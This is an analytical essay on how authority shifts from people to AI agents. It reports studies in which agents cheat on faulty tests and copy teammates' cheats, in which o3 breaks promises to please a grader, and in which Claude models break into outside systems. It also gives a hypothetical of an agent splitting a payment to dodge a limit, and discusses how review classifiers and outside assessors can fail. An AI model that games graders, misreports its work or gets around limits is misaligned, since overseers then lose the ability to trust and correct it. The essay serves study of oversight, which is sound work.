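An AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, normally do not change after release, so an agent that makes a mistake on Monday runs on the same weights on Tuesday. But the text it reads grows during a task, so it may do something at step 50 that it would not have done at step 1.

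AI agents that see a teammate cheat can become more likely to cheat on later problems. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test contained a mistake, so that correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Some agents first worked on a problem with a teammate's successful cheat in view, and others with an empty record of teammates' work. All then received a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of the agents that had seen the cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 per cent of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes from the first, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

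So an agent's history affected how it acted even though its weights never changed. Freezing a model, as aviation regulators prefer, stops it from learning in use, but memory can still change what an agent does. Clearing the memory between tasks would help, but it would make the agent somewhat less useful.

The distinction also affects whether AI agents in markets would collude as the Q-learning programs did. An agent with fixed weights cannot learn to collude by adjusting a table over 850,000 periods. It may not need to, since its training included much writing about price wars, and it can remember within a task how a rival reacted. It might equally apply what it has read about competition law and refuse to collude. Vaid notes that researchers have recently begun to examine collusion among language-model agents. The Q-learning results cannot be assumed to apply to such agents.

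### When a limit is in the way

Suppose a company tells the agent that pays its invoices to clear them all by Friday, and one invoice is for £8,000, above the agent's limit of £5,000 a payment. An ordinary payment program would return an error. A goal-directed agent might ask a member of staff to approve the payment, as the company would want, but it might instead get around the limit by splitting the invoice into two payments of £4,000. It could do this without any interest in money or power, simply because the limit prevents it from finishing the task.

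Knight's controls failed because nobody had connected them, and connecting them would have solved the problem. The main thing goals add is that a limit also has to withstand a capable agent's attempts to complete its task. The bank's daily cap would still hold if the agent split its payments, since splitting them doesn't reduce their total, but a rule that exists only in the agent's instructions might not.

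The way developers train agents can make the problem worse. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and an automated grader scores the results. Training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they intended, but it could learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

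Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish a model that pursues reward from one that does what its developer wants. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy was taught that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other was taught the reverse. Both were then given a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and could finish the work only by breaking that promise.

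| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A further experiment suggests that training had made it favour the grader in particular, not just obey everyone more. Højmark and colleagues taught copies that the grader preferred one harmless style of code, such as double quotation marks, and that users, OpenAI's leadership or European law preferred the opposite. The tendency to side with the grader grew during training, averaged over 14 kinds of coding task. When two of the other authorities disagreed, the models' choices changed comparatively little between early and late versions.

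Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. Another group had trained a copy of the open model gpt-oss-120b, and it learned to pass programming tests by altering them. On short tasks, beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's coding style by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating copy's by 86. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points in the original to 15 in the cheating copy. The invented documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the cheating copies had apparently become more sensitive to graders in general.

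The o3 figures come from a single training run without safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks, so 87 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often a product would break promises. The extra training on invented documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways, though that would not easily explain why the effect grew between versions. Højmark and colleagues report related signs in newer models. They say that Anthropic monitored the internal workings of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs of attention to a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, even where neither the task nor the model had mentioned one. They also report that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way.

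The concern also applies outside exercises. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how their test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

### How cheating spreads

The Flash Crash showed that programs can together produce behaviour that none of them produces alone. Vaid's 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, suggest that the same is true of AI agents, though through a different mechanism. When agents worked alone on a problem with a faulty test, 7 per cent cheated. When they saw a cheat marked "accepted" in the record of their teammates' work, 94 per cent cheated. The marks came from an automatic check that accepted any code that passed the visible tests.

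Agents in teams sometimes cheated before there was any example to copy. A third did so in the first round after reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Vaid traced this to the sentence they had read. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading it, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated when the record was empty and the sentence was missing.

Catching the cheat helped less than one might expect, since a rejected cheat still shows the next agent how to pass the test. When the record noted that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, and nearly all of the cheats in the record were marked as rejected.

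Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of other agents cheating rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. That comparison may exaggerate the neighbours' influence, because cheating agents tended to be in the same networks and working on the same problem. The experiments in which Vaid changed only the record are better evidence of cause and effect. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

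Warnings reduced cheating more when they came early. With one cheater in an unmarked record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One message from an honest agent, naming the faulty test and the rule, cut this to 12, and two messages cut it to 2. A warning had much less effect once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82 per cent still cheated after reading it.

The choice of model also made a large difference. Most of Vaid's experiments used one small OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. In another 2026 study that Vaid mentions, however, an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates far more often than an OpenAI model did, so it would be rash to conclude that one company has solved the problem.

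These results do not show that the agents shared a goal of beating the system. Vaid suggests that they may have taken the word "accepted" as permission, or found a method in the record that they had not thought of. Under either explanation, testing one agent is a poor guide to how 200 will behave together. The firms in the Flash Crash could at least assume that their programs would follow the same rules after watching one another. A company whose agents read each other's work has to test them in groups, with some bad work already in the shared record.

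### A better score or more authority?

The evidence supports the conclusion that agents misbehaved to get a good score. Højmark and colleagues' models broke promises to satisfy a grader, and Vaid's agents cheated to pass a test. METR's conclusion about the Hugging Face attack is similar. None of these results shows that an agent sought control of anything once it had its score, although people who worry about power-seeking AI could read them as an early stage of what they fear.

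The settings also made misconduct more likely. Vaid's agents could not pass honestly because the test was wrong, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately created a conflict between the grader and everyone else. Most office work can be finished honestly, but some of it involves impossible requests or badly chosen targets, such as some sales quotas. An agent that handles thousands of tasks a day will meet some of these.

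The right remedy depends on why an agent breaks rules. If it does so to raise its score, better scoring should help. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. But an agent that broke rules to gain authority would have no reason to stop when the scoring improved. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Their measurement cannot separate the two, because both models do what seems likely to win approval.

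The motive matters less to the person whose systems an agent has entered, because the damage is real even if the agent was pursuing a test score. A score-seeking agent might also be unreliable in real use, where there may be no grader and nothing else to keep its behaviour in line with what the developers intended.

### Evidence that would separate the two

Christiano worries that training might produce influence-seeking systems. This is hard to test while researchers count every broken rule as a sign of influence-seeking. An agent that takes extra access may need it for the task, or it may be careless, like people who accept every permission an app requests. To separate these explanations from a desire for authority, researchers would have to offer access that does not help with the task and vary what the agent gives up or gains by keeping it.

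| What the agent is after | Takes access the task doesn't need | Keeps it even if its score suffers | Takes it even if it will expire unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finished task or a high score | No, except through carelessness | No | No, except through carelessness |
| Authority as a general means to later ends | Yes | Sometimes, if the later benefit is large enough | No |
| Authority for its own sake | Yes | Yes | Yes |

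Suppose researchers give an agent 1,000 unrelated tasks, from translating letters to tidying spreadsheets, and each time offer it an administrator's password that it doesn't need. In another 1,000 tasks, they offer something equally unnecessary that gives it no power, such as a choice of screen colours. If the agent accepts the password 40 times and the colours 38 times, it is probably just careless. If it accepts the password 300 times, the researchers could repeat the test and deduct points for holding it. A fall to about 40 would suggest that the agent had taken the password because it expected to score better. If it still accepted the password about 300 times, the score could not explain why.

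The agent might recognise such an offer as a test. Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method of teaching two copies of a model opposite beliefs could be used to study other tendencies that are hard to test for this reason. One copy could learn that permissions last after a task ends, and the other that they expire at once. Neither would read anything about permissions in the task itself. If the first copy collected many more permissions than the second across unrelated tasks, it would be treating authority as useful for later. The method would work only if the training changed the models' beliefs without making them suspicious, and the researchers doubt that it always will with more capable models.

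Researchers should also look for such behaviour in records of ordinary work, and trace any they find to its cause. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of AI misconduct to establish whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Developers could test the second point by repeating part of the training with a corrected grader. If the agent then stopped collecting access it didn't need, the old grading was probably responsible. If it continued under several different graders, even though doing so lowered its score each time, it would be very hard to argue that it was only pursuing a high score.

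## Will people notice the handover, and could they reverse it in time?

An AI agent whose only goal is a good score can still gain a lot of authority, because people may give it away. Programmers adopted AI agents earlier than most other workers, and the companies that supply the agents record what users allow them to do. Those records are the best evidence so far on how people delegate work and how closely they keep checking it.

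### What programmers let their agents do

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on its user's computer. Anthropic reported that by spring 2026 users averaged 20 hours a week with it. Under the default settings they had to approve each action, but they could turn approval off.

Anthropic studied how people let an AI agent work without approval. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces part of the study, which describes a gradual shift and "a steady accumulation of trust". jc-aiwiki, a set of notes on AI research, gives the main figures. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approval about 20 per cent of the time, while people with 750 or more did so over 40 per cent of the time. The very longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between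 October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was steady, with no jump when a new model came out, so better models were probably not the whole reason. Most stretches stayed short, with a median of 45 seconds.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching for trouble. This is a sensible way to supervise work that is easy to undo, as much programming is, but it would be a poor way to supervise payments.

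Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. About 62 per cent of users had either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. Users approved 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of its plans, so they still cared what it did. The high approval rate does not prove they were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of commands if one in 100 were dangerous.

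In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for most individual and team subscribers so that a program called a classifier, rather than the user, reviews each action. The classifier blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. In October the company announced that it would extend this arrangement to most of its Claude apps. Users can still choose to approve everything themselves, and Anthropic recommends that they review high-stakes changes.

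Within about six months of the study, software had replaced people as the usual approver of each action. This is a very good example of the gradual handover that some people expect, since every step had a good reason. But the company announced the handover and published data to justify it.

Other organisations may find it harder to see what they have handed over. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that 12 either gave users no way to monitor usage or only notified them when they reached a limit. A company that relied on these products would have to keep its own records to know how much its agents were doing. With five of the 30, users could not easily step in once the agent had started.

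### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Before changing the default, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and gave them programming work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

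The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers caught six that the classifier had let through. Adding human approval to the classifier would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and the testers had little to lose from a mistake because the code was not theirs. People might take more care over their own files. Figures from real use also show less harm with the classifier, though they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. People who choose different settings may also do different work, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference. The classifier is also not reliable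 against a determined opponent. After Anthropic had strengthened it, it still missed 7 per cent of a set of attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research.

The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This decline matters under the new arrangement because the classifier hands control back to the user after blocking three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. The user then has to judge a situation the software has flagged as suspicious, after a long period of not having to look. People who get fewer requests may be fresher, but they will also know less about what the agent has been doing.

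Asking people to write their own rules in advance may not help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that people whom the agent asked for permission at each step approved 40 per cent of the requests that went beyond their task. People who had first written a permission policy approved 67 per cent of the overreaching requests that still reached them, perhaps because they trusted their policy to have removed the dangerous ones. The analysis was exploratory and covered only seven kinds of action, but the difference was large.

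An agent's requests for approval are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the user could not tell from the request what it would do. For instance, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

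Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong automated advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 46 per cent, and the inexperienced radiologists were correct only 20 per cent of the time.

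### Skill loss, and what Bainbridge had already described

A reviewer who catches a mistake must still be able to do the job. The best-known evidence that AI can weaken this ability comes from Poland, where *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 highly experienced doctors at four centres. The centres began using AI in late 2021 to point out growths during bowel examinations. After that, the doctors used it in some examinations and not in others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

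Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The fall remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex, among other things.

This was an observational study, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the doctors' workload. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have lost the habit of searching carefully more than the ability to recognise a growth, and if so, a little practice might restore the habit. Either way, patients on the days without AI got a worse examination, and the decline showed up only in a comparison of hundreds of records.

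Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the control of industrial plants, described much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She pointed out that operators lose skills they do not use, yet must still take over when the work is hardest. People's attention slips after about half an hour of watching a screen on which almost nothing happens. If managers install a machine because it decides better than a person, they cannot expect a person to check its decisions as it makes them. An automatic controller may also hide a fault until it can no longer compensate for it. Bainbridge foresaw that later supervisors would never have done the work by hand.

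Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these ironies apply to AI agents and that developers' design choices make them worse. The person supervising an agent is usually also its user, who wants the result and loses time by checking it. The agent decides when to ask the user, and it produces reasoning, plans and tool results faster than anyone can read them. Developers judge it mainly by its speed and how many tasks it completes.

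Several of the effects they describe go beyond those Bainbridge described. The operators she wrote about read instruments that showed the state of the plant, whereas an agent's supervisor often reads the agent's own summary, which may leave out a failure. Developers also often train AI models on what people approve, while the machines she wrote about did not learn from their operators' approval. Suppose an agent writes two reports on the same work, one confident and one that mentions a doubtful assumption. A tired reviewer will probably approve the confident one more readily. If those approvals feed into training, the next version will sound more confident and give its reviewers even less reason to look closely.

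Mitchell and colleagues suggest this loop is possible but do not measure it. It is plausible, given that the o3 models described earlier learned to do whatever they predicted their grader would reward, and here the grader would be a person who had stopped reading.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise an action that is part of a longer plan. That difference may make adaptation harder, but it does not mean adaptation would fail. The experienced users who interrupt more often may be adapting already. Still, the problems Bainbridge described have persisted through 40 years of experience with autopilots, and airlines manage them with compulsory practice rather than relying on pilots to adapt.

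### Resistance that anyone can see

Many people have noticed AI and objected to it. In September 2026 the two largest American school districts restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. American dockworkers struck for three days in October 2024, partly over automated equipment. The Teamsters union has pressed California to require a trained person in every heavy self-driving lorry, but the governor vetoed such bills in 2023 and 2024.

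Some have gone to court. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued Workday, whose software had screened the applications. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because they had allegedly let its software reject applicants for them. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times.

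The principle was publicly disputed the same month. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, publicly supported keeping people in charge. Newsweek reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task such as driving a car.

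This evidence suggests that a handover would meet some opposition, but it is less reassuring about the kind of handover people are least likely to notice. School bans restrict what students may use and don't address what machines may decide. Dockworkers can see a crane, and a rejected applicant knows she didn't get the job, but a change in a permission setting gives people much less to object to. Amodei's distinction is clear in extreme cases, but a gradual handover would pass through intermediate cases where it is less clear.

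### How long three corrections took

Noticing a problem is of little use if nobody can act on it. The table gives the delays in three of the older cases.

| | Detection | Halt | Remedy | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Within minutes | A five-second pause in futures trading, about 13 minutes after the large sale began | The worst trades cancelled after the close; new trading halts about five weeks later | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic system, then stock exchanges and the SEC |
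| 737 MAX, 2018–2020 | Official warning nine days after the first crash | Four and a half months after the first crash, three days after the second | New software and pilot training; American flights allowed again after 20 months | China's regulator, then others, including the FAA |
| Robodebt, 2016–2021 | Public reports about three months after the full launch | About 35 months after those reports | Refunds from 2020; compensation settlement approved in 2021 | Claimants and the Federal Court, then the government |

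A circuit breaker, a rule fixed in advance that stops trading when a measurement passes a limit, reversed the handover of authority in the Flash Crash. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's breaker paused trading if pending orders would have moved the price too far. At 2:45 p.m. it stopped trading in E-mini futures for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price began to recover. But many shares kept falling for several minutes because the pause did not apply to them. In June 2010 the SEC approved similar pauses for individual shares, starting with those in the S&P 500.

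The fallback was the people and firms willing to buy once they had time to look. It helped that a market can stop trading for a while, as it does every night.

Grounding an aircraft type takes authority back from every plane of that type, including those that have shown no fault. China's regulator grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later. The FAA had warned pilots about the faulty nose-down commands after the first crash. In December 2018 its staff estimated that an uncorrected fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, as the House committee's investigation later revealed. But the agency let the planes keep flying and relied on pilots to cope while Boeing changed the software.

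Airlines could ground the MAX because they had other aircraft to fly. Fewer than 400 MAXs were in service. Airlines delayed retiring older aircraft, leased others and cancelled flights, which was expensive but did not halt air travel.

A class action lets one person sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Few people would pay a lawyer to dispute a debt of A$2,000, but hundreds of thousands of such debts together are worth a lawyer's time. In Robodebt, Amato's individual case and the government's own legal advice led to the halt. The class action, which began the same month, led to a settlement, approved in 2021, that added A$112 million in compensation to the refunds. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence.

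Robodebt's fallback was the older way of checking debts, along with records that identified the people affected. Robodebt took by far the longest of the three systems to stop, even though it was the least disruptive to switch off. Benefit payments did not depend on it, so the government could stop raising debts without leaving anyone short of money.

So the delay had little to do with how complicated the machine was. The exchange had decided in advance when to stop trading, and nobody had to admit a mistake. Aviation regulators had the power to ground the MAX but used it only after a second crash. The body that could have stopped Robodebt expected savings from it, and outsiders had to go to court to force it to act. AI won't change that pattern by itself, so organisations that give AI authority would do well to decide beforehand who can stop it and on what evidence.

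Three famous failures are a small sample, and a biased one, because faults that engineers correct within hours rarely lead to a report. The typical fault was probably corrected faster than these, but the ones corrected slowly did the most damage.

### A doubling every 3.6 months

AI may change faster than the institutions that have to correct it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, and estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software.

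Something that doubles at this rate grows in t months by a factor of

2^(t/3.6)

Over the four and a half months between the Lion Air crash and the grounding of the MAX, that is a factor of 2.4. Over the 20 months of the grounding it is 47, and over the 35 months it took to stop Robodebt after the first public reports, it is more than 800. The MAX that returned to service was the same aircraft with a correction, but a government that took 35 months to act on a faulty AI model might well find that several later models had already replaced it, without anyone checking them for the same fault.

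The comparison doesn't show that authority doubles every 3.6 months, because a model doesn't gain new permissions just by improving. Few people would delegate an important task to a model that fails half the time. Harm depends on what an agent can access and how many copies are running, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

The horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for METR's uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. One possible bias could also affect the doubling time, though testing for it would require data that METR has not released.

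Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a more serious objection. Naam compared time horizons estimated from METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would mean a lag of only about 18 months, or five doublings at 3.6 months each. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the trend would predict. If that continues, a doubling time of 3.6 months is the wrong measure of how fast AI becomes useful in ordinary organisations.

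AI can also shorten the time to detection, and incidents at Anthropic illustrate both the delay and the possible gain. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that wrongly had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, which the search had missed. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR.

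The fourth case therefore went unnoticed for about seven months, or nearly two doublings, at a company that employs many people to look for such cases. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, finding the same four cases and no others as serious. No human team could have read so much, but a Claude model reviewing the behaviour of other Claude models may share some of their blind spots.

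### One model in many places

The MAX was one aircraft type among many, but a few AI models may serve hospitals, banks and benefits agencies at once. A fault in one model would then affect all of them, and so would switching it off. The older cases offer little guidance on this, but a recent software failure does. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks that had little in common except this supplier. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many of the machines could not start properly, and staff had to repair them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

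A supplier that runs its AI model on its own computers can restore the previous version for every customer at once, a fallback that a grounded aircraft lacks. But the previous version may have the same fault if the company trained it in much the same way. And if customers run their own copies of an openly available model, its developer cannot recall them.

When there is nothing to restore, the cost of stopping depends on how soon people can do the work. Suppose a fault in a hospital group's scheduling system does £100,000 of harm a day, and the supplier needs 60 days to correct it. Leaving the system on will cost £6 million. Switching it off costs £300,000 a day until staff can schedule by hand, so stopping costs less only if they can take over in under 20 days. If they have kept in practice and need five days, stopping costs £1.5 million and the hospitals should stop. If they can't take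 over before the supplier has finished, stopping costs £18 million, and the hospitals will keep using a system they know to be faulty.

The managers in this example still have the formal right to switch the system off, but that right has lost most of its practical value.

Reversing only part of the handover can avoid some of these problems. The managers might stop the system from cancelling operations but still let it propose dates, or they might switch it off at one hospital first. They can do this only if engineers have built the system so that people can withdraw one power at a time.

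### Outsiders inside the laboratories

The public has little chance of noticing a handover inside the AI companies, where agents do a growing share of the research. The main remedy tried so far is to bring in outside assessors. Early in 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

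In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

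If the risk is low only because capability is limited, it may not stay low for long. If horizons do double every 3.6 months, a finding of low risk would need to be renewed several times a year. A review that arrives three months after the date it covers would already be almost one doubling behind.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote but did neither. The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. According to Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, the team's six members have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of information, such as customers' data or details of how its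 models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, including METR. OpenAI can also redact confidential information and can ask the assessors to delay publication.

The first results show the value and limits of this access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Someone who read only Anthropic's conclusion might not have learned this. For the related *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the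 redactions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

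The point about authority is the strongest. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change. METR's staff can publish, and they have already improved detection somewhat, since the search for their transcripts helped uncover the January incident, but they can't halt anything. In all three older cases, stopping the machine depended on an exchange, a regulator or a court that the machine's operator could not dismiss.

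### Measuring the handover

An organisation can find out how much authority its AI has in practice if it measures more than approvals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice errors planted in their ordinary work. It also recommends blocking the faulty actions before they can do harm.

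Planted errors make it possible to calculate a share of real review:

share really reviewed = share of decisions that people open × share of planted errors they catch

Suppose an agency's managers believe that staff check 80 per cent of the AI's decisions. The records show that staff open 60 per cent of the files and catch one in four of the errors planted in them, so they effectively check only 15 per cent of decisions. The gap between 80 and 15 measures how hidden the handover is. If it grows from year to year while the agency's published error rate stays the same, authority is moving to the AI without anyone noticing. The handover isn't hidden if managers know the figure is 15 per cent and accept it, though it may still be unwise.

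Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that staff may learn to game the measure. Reviewers who know that errors are planted may look for those and miss real ones. An agency could reduce the problem by basing the planted errors on recent real mistakes and withholding individual results from anyone who sets pay.

To test reversibility, the organisation has to switch the machine off, because records of normal work, unlike a trial, can't show what would happen without it. It can start with an hour in one office and time how long staff take to handle the usual work with no more errors than usual. The hospital group in the example would need that time to stay below 20 days. To detect a decline long before an emergency, the group could also have staff do a sample of cases unaided every few months and compare the results with earlier ones, as the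 Polish researchers did with examinations.

A regulator could run a drill by ordering several organisations, on the same morning, to stop using one named model for one kind of decision. It could then measure how long each took to comply and how many needed the same consultants or temporary staff. Some might first have to find out which of their systems used the model.
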